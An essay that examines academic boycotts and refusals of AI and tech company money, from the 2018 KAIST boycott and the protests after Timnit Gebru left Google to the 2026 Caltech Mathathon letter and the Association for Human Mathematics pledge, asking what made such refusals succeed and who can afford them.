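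Universities can't win back many of the researchers who left for companies by raising salaries. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that they shouldn't try, because pay within academia is already growing more unequal. Universities can instead offer the freedom to choose a topic and publish whatever the results are. That freedom is worth less to researchers who can't afford the computing they need, so public money for computing may do more to keep them than the same amount spent on a few large salaries.

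## What past refusals achieved

According to the bargaining argument, refusing a company's money would make a difference if enough researchers did it together. Academics have tried this several times since 2018, and their clearest success was against a university.

### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. Times Higher Education reported that Korean media had suggested the centre was working on unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March, according to CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’*. In early April he organised an open letter signed by 56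 AI and robotics researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known people in the field.

Fortune (2018) reported that the signatories said they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. During the boycott, they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects. KAIST did not have to close the centre or drop Hanwha for the boycott to end, though the signatories objected to Hanwha too. The Future of Life Institute (2018) noted that the company made cluster munitions and that Norway had excluded it from a national investment fund on ethical grounds.

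KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, said that the threat saddened him and that the university had no intention of developing such weapons. The centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and training for aviation, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. Walsh at first thought this left some questions unanswered. But Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that by 9 April the signatories had accepted the president's promise and ended the boycott, which had lasted about a week and affected only their contact with KAIST.

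The KAIST boycotters got exactly what they asked for, but it's hard to tell whether any research changed. KAIST may never have planned to build autonomous weapons, in which case the boycott stopped nothing. If it did plan to, outsiders can't inspect a military laboratory to check whether it kept its word. People also disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires, and software for unmanned navigation could guide an armed submarine.

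The promise still has some value, because a KAIST engineer who doesn't want to work on a weapon can quote the president, and the signatories could resume the boycott if KAIST broke it. But if Shin's denial was true, KAIST gave up nothing by making it.

### The refusals after Timnit Gebru left Google

Timnit Gebru and Google disagree about how she left. Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, and several colleagues had submitted a paper on the risks of large language models to the FAccT conference. She says managers told her to withdraw it or remove her name. She complained about this, and about Google's record on diversity, in an email to an internal mailing list. On 2 December 2020 she wrote on Twitter that Google had fired her over the email.

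Google says that Gebru sent a list of demands it had to meet for her to stay, and that it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said the paper "ignored too much relevant research" (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). Employees who supported Gebru replied that her manager had approved the paper and nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it, VentureBeat reported. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and publicly defended her. The company accused Mitchell of removing confidential documents.

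In an open letter, Gebru's supporters demanded that Dean and the others responsible explain the decision to the ethics team and the public, and that Google commit to research integrity and academic freedom. By late March 2021, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people had signed.

Academics sacrifice very little by signing a letter, but some gave up funding. Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Canada who studies the social effects of AI, had applied for a Google award a few days before Gebru left. In March 2021 Google offered him $60,000 to study how companies use AI that supposedly detects emotions. He turned it down in solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell. In his letter, quoted in *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report published by KTVZ, he said he might work with Google again once its leaders had "addressed the harms they've caused".

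Google told CNN that it had made more than 6,500 academic grants in 15 years and that Stark was the first person to turn one down. He may have been the first to refuse a grant after winning it, but Google's count can't include people who never applied. The money also mattered little to Google, whose parent company took in about $182 billion in 2020, or about $60,000 every ten seconds.

Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he could no longer accept its money because he objected to how the company treated its employees. His research is on data storage, so he had no particular need to look independent of Google. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell, and one other academic stayed away from an invitation-only online robotics event.

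Some researchers also refused to review Google's papers until it changed its stance on Gebru. This was hard at the largest machine-learning conferences, which hide authors' names from reviewers. Even if a reviewer recognised a Google paper and declined to review it, another volunteer would have to do so, and the refusal hurt Google only if the conference couldn't find one.

FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021. Gebru had co-founded the conference, but Michael Ekstrand, one of its organisers, said she took no part in the decision. He called the suspension a pause while FAccT reconsidered its policy, and said Google could apply the next year "on equal footing" with everyone else, according to Times Higher Education. The 2021 conference was online, which probably made the money easier to give up.

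In May 2021 three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, jointly announced that they would no longer take Google's money. Gebru was a co-founder of Black in AI. Groups like these spend much of their sponsors' money on workshops and travel grants. Unless another sponsor replaced Google, refusing would hurt members who couldn't otherwise afford to attend a conference.

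Google apologised for how Gebru's departure had made some employees question their place there, and it changed some of its procedures for research and diversity, but it didn't reinstate Gebru or Mitchell. It announced the main changes in February, before Stark turned down his award and FAccT suspended the sponsorship. The open letter and the reviewers' refusals came early enough to have influenced these changes, but so did the protest by Google's own staff, who would have been much harder to replace than a few grant applicants.

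Academics who publicly refuse money seldom announce when they start taking it again, so it's hard to find out how long most of these refusals lasted. Other conferences didn't follow FAccT. The president of ICML told CNN within weeks that his conference was open to Google's sponsorship for 2021, and Google went on sponsoring both ICML and NeurIPS.

### The letter against the Mathathon

In 2026 a group at Caltech, many of them undergraduates, organised a contest called the Mathathon. A hundred teams would each get 40 hours and $20,000 in AI credits to solve an open problem in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to supply the credits, worth $2 million in all.

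On 9 September, current and former Caltech mathematicians published *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026). They said they had already proposed ways to restructure the contest and found the organisers' answers inadequate. They now wanted the organisers to "give up this harmful enterprise entirely". The letter eventually had 771 signatories, including Peter Scholze, one of the world's most prominent mathematicians. Eight of the first ten were doctoral students at Caltech. The first, Tasmin Chu, wants mathematicians to refuse all gifts from AI companies.

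The signatories' main complaint was about unpaid work. Students would produce proofs in a hurry, companies would advertise the most impressive ones, and other mathematicians would spend weeks checking them. Someone who had worked on the same problem for years might have to abandon it. The signatories added that most mathematicians could never get $20,000 in credits to prove a result.

The organisers had partly anticipated the complaint about checking. Caltech Mathathon (2026), the contest's website, said that teams would have to defend their results before leading mathematicians and that some prizes would be awarded only after the mathematical community had verified the results. These rules would discourage careless proofs, but they still relied on other people to check them.

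The signatories also called it "empirically dubious" that AI could solve conjectures faster than human mathematicians. That claim now looks wrong. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

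OpenAI withdrew the day after the letter appeared. It was unclear at the time how much of the $2 million in credits the company had been due to supply. McKay (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'* that the company called AI's effect on mathematics disruptive, whereas the signatories had called it destructive. Dan Roberts, who leads research at OpenAI, said the company wanted to talk more with mathematicians about how to use the technology.

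OpenAI had another reason to avoid a quarrel that week. Two days before it withdrew, it had announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had just published work with a colleague on the same problem, said that the company might have benefited from his conversations with chatbots. OpenAI could not rule out that anonymized data from such conversations had helped to improve its models. This account comes from *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on Business Insider's coverage. The letter may have persuaded OpenAI to leave, but it might not have done so without the Navier–Stokes dispute.

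The organisers didn't give in. They wrote that they hadn't meant to cause such a controversy, thanked people for their comments, and defended the contest as a way to keep young people excited about mathematics. Anthropic and other sponsors stayed. The contest's website had at one point promised more than $1 million in credits without listing OpenAI as a supporter, so the organisers may not have needed OpenAI's credits to run the contest. By late November the contest carried the name of another organisation, SAIR, as well as Caltech's, according to Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*.

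So the signatories drove away a sponsor but failed to stop the event.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

Three days after the letter, some mathematicians announced a more lasting refusal. They founded the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose main goal is to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies" (AHM communications group, 2026, *The Association for Human Mathematics*). Membership is free and open to anyone in mathematical research from graduate students upwards.

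All members make two public commitments, set out in the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members*:

- They won't work with commercial AI companies by providing "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity".
- They won't publish mathematical texts that an AI model generated, including papers, referee reports and lecture notes.

Members can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members don't use AI models in their research at all.

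The association had 808 members in early October, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October it had grown by a quarter to 1,008 members, with 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). The caucus's share stayed at around 65%. The milder Leiden Declaration has more than twice as many signatories.

The pledge covers what members give to companies and doesn't mention taking money from them. A mathematician could accept a gift from OpenAI for unrelated work and keep the pledge, as long as OpenAI didn't use the gift as publicity. The pledge also leaves unclear whether a member outside the AI-free caucus would break it by discussing an unfinished proof with a chatbot. Buckmaster's complaint suggests that this could supply a company with mathematical knowledge.

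On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics, the Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged all mathematicians to stop working with the company. In the association's *Statements* (2026), its members complained that OpenAI had ignored the mathematicians on its own advisory group, who had said that leading AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. If that is right, advising the company from inside worked no better than refusing.

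Actu Alt Plus reports that OpenAI is also financing a programme at the Simons Foundation, a major private funder of mathematics. The company does not need the association's members if enough other mathematicians join that programme. No AI company has shown any sign so far of changing its conduct because of the pledge, though the association was less than three months old in early December.

The association's founders expected several objections, including that the alarm is overblown and that AI will make mathematics more democratic. In the announcement, they answered only by urging people who believe this to look around, talk to colleagues and think again. But a student whose department has no specialist in her subject might learn a great deal from a good model, and she gains nothing from a rule that mainly protects people who already have expert colleagues. The caucus is optional partly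 for this reason, so members can still use AI to learn and explore.

Actu Alt Plus has a different weakness, which is that membership is a public signature that no journal or university enforces. Its ban on sharing knowledge may also be too broad. Read literally, it would stop a member from telling OpenAI about a mistake in one of the company's proofs, even though members complain that companies release poorly checked results.

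At an MIT discussion in November, leading mathematicians considered the prospects for colleagues who embrace AI and for "AI vegans" who abstain from it (Jennifer Chu, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, 2026).

### Pledges in machine learning

By early December 2026, machine-learning academics had made no widely known pledge to withhold their work from AI companies. The closest precedents are from 2018. That July, more than 2,000 people, many of them AI researchers, pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. They ruled out one kind of work, whoever paid for it, so a signatory could still take Google's money to improve its search engine.

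The same year, more than 3,000 people, mostly in machine learning, promised not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers for access. This boycott of a company was easy to join because the field already published most of its work in free journals and conference proceedings. The publisher launched the journal in January 2019 anyway and found other people to write for it.

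A pledge like the mathematicians' would require machine-learning academics to give up much more. Many mathematicians can do their research without a company's computers, and few have students who need a company's data. A machine-learning professor who promised not to give any AI company labour or knowledge would have to stop writing papers with company researchers and discourage students from taking company internships. Such a pledge would be harder to organise, but it might have more effect because companies want to hire machine-learning academics' students and use their methods.

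### What made the difference

KAIST's critics had three advantages. Their demand was narrow, KAIST valued academic approval, and it couldn't easily replace people as eminent as Hinton and Russell. The number of people mattered much less, since 56 got the promise they wanted from KAIST while more than 3,000 failed to stop a journal.

| Refusal | What people demanded | What agreeing would have cost | Could the target replace them? | Result |
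|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST boycott | A promise not to develop certain weapons | Nothing, if KAIST had no such plans | Not easily | KAIST made the promise |
| Journal boycott | No subscription journal in machine learning | The publisher's business plan | Yes, with other authors | The publisher went ahead |
| Refusals of Google's money | Repair of the harm to Gebru, Mitchell and their team | An admission that managers had acted badly | Yes, with other applicants | No concession clearly due to them |
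| Mathathon letter | Cancellation of the contest | The whole event, for the organisers | Yes, with other contestants and judges | OpenAI left but the organisers carried on |
| AHM's appeal about OpenAI | An end to mathematicians' work with the company | Outside help with mathematics, for OpenAI | Partly, with other mathematicians and its own models | No known change so far |

The failures show that a narrow demand isn't enough. Cancelling one student contest is a very narrow demand, but the organisers would have lost everything they had planned. The Mathathon's organisers and the journal's publisher also had good reason to want academics' approval, and still refused. How much the target would lose by conceding, compared with refusing, seems to matter more.

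OpenAI's withdrawal also fits this pattern. The company lost little by leaving, since it no longer had to supply its share of the credits and got out of an argument. KAIST gave up even less if it had never planned to build the weapons. Five cases are too few to prove that any particular condition is necessary, and they may be unrepresentative, because journalists pay more attention to successful or dramatic boycotts than to ones that faded away.

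Past refusals suggest how academics could design a better boycott. Suppose a company's research contracts let it hold back papers for six months. The professors it most wants to work with could refuse to sign any new contract until it reduced the delay to 30 days. Unlike a demand that the company "become ethical," this demand would let the company agree without losing much, outsiders check the new contracts, and the professors go back to work the next morning.

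Timing can also help a refusal succeed. The letter about the Mathathon appeared weeks before the contest, when mathematicians were already criticizing OpenAI. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in the same month as the conference, which left Google less time to respond beforehand.

### Refusing to persuade and refusing on principle

A refusal meant to change what a company does has failed if the company ignores it. But some people refuse because they don't want to be associated with the company, and their refusal can achieve its purpose immediately, whether or not the company changes.

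Stark's refusal was partly an attempt to set terms for Google and partly a show of support for Gebru, Mitchell and their remaining colleagues. His letter gave conditions for working with Google again, but they were too vague for anyone to tell when Google had met them. He told CNN that the award was something he "just couldn't take", and that his first thought had been to support the researchers. Gebru appreciated the refusal and called it "a pretty huge deal", especially for someone early in their career. As a show of support it succeeded, even though Google barely noticed the money.

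The association's founders have also mixed the two aims. The Association for Human Mathematics gives a reason of conscience on its home page: "we strive not to be complicit". The pledge suits that aim, because members keep their distance from every commercial AI company for as long as they belong. But it is weak as a threat. The KAIST researchers told the university exactly how to end their boycott, whereas the pledge sets no conditions that OpenAI could meet to get mathematicians back, so it gives the company no reason to change.

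The association could add such a condition for particular companies. For example, it might promise to end its appeal against OpenAI if the company followed its advisory group's statement on testing advanced problems. Members who object to AI companies on principle could still keep the broader pledge.

Academics can refuse on principle without having many allies or being hard to replace. But to influence colleagues or support someone like Gebru, they need to say publicly why they refused. A professor who quietly declines to apply for an award keeps a clear conscience, but colleagues won't know about the refusal.

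### Who can afford to refuse

Stark said that he could turn down Google's money because his department had enough, but that many people couldn't afford to. The award would have paid for extra research. He was an assistant professor, so researchers don't always need tenure to be able to refuse.

Suppose two professors each turn down $60,000. One has $540,000 in other grants, so refusing cuts the lab's possible budget by a tenth. The other has $20,000, so refusing cuts it by three-quarters, and that professor may be unable to pay a doctoral student next year. If most of the people who refuse are at rich universities, poorer departments will depend more on company money, and their research will be easier to dismiss as biased.

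Tenured professors who sign a pledge can lose collaborators, consulting fees and students, but they keep their jobs. Doctoral students risk more, because they will soon be looking for work and the association publishes its members' names, which a recruiter at an AI company could find years later. A student whose supervisor works with OpenAI would also have to refuse to help with the supervisor's project.

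Yet students have often been the first to object. The Caltech doctoral students who signed the Mathathon letter criticised an event at their own university, months or years before they would need recommendations from its professors. They may have cared more, since AI will affect more of their careers than of Scholze's. But senior signatories gave them some protection, because it is harder to punish a student for signing a letter that a famous mathematician has also signed.

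A boycott can also harm students who don't want to join it. The signatories warned that taking part in the Mathathon could hurt contestants' future reputations. They presented this as concern for young mathematicians, but it could sound like a threat coming from people who will later decide whom to hire. An undergraduate at a small college might have had no other chance to use $20,000 of AI credits or to explain a proof to leading mathematicians.

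Senior academics can make refusal fairer by bearing more of the losses themselves. Before refusing a grant on principle, a professor can make sure that the refusal won't end a student's stipend. Professors can also let students decide whether to take internships. A rich department could set aside money for people who turn down company awards, as Princeton did for researchers who lost funding from fossil fuel companies. With $600,000 a year, the department could replace ten awards the size of Stark's.
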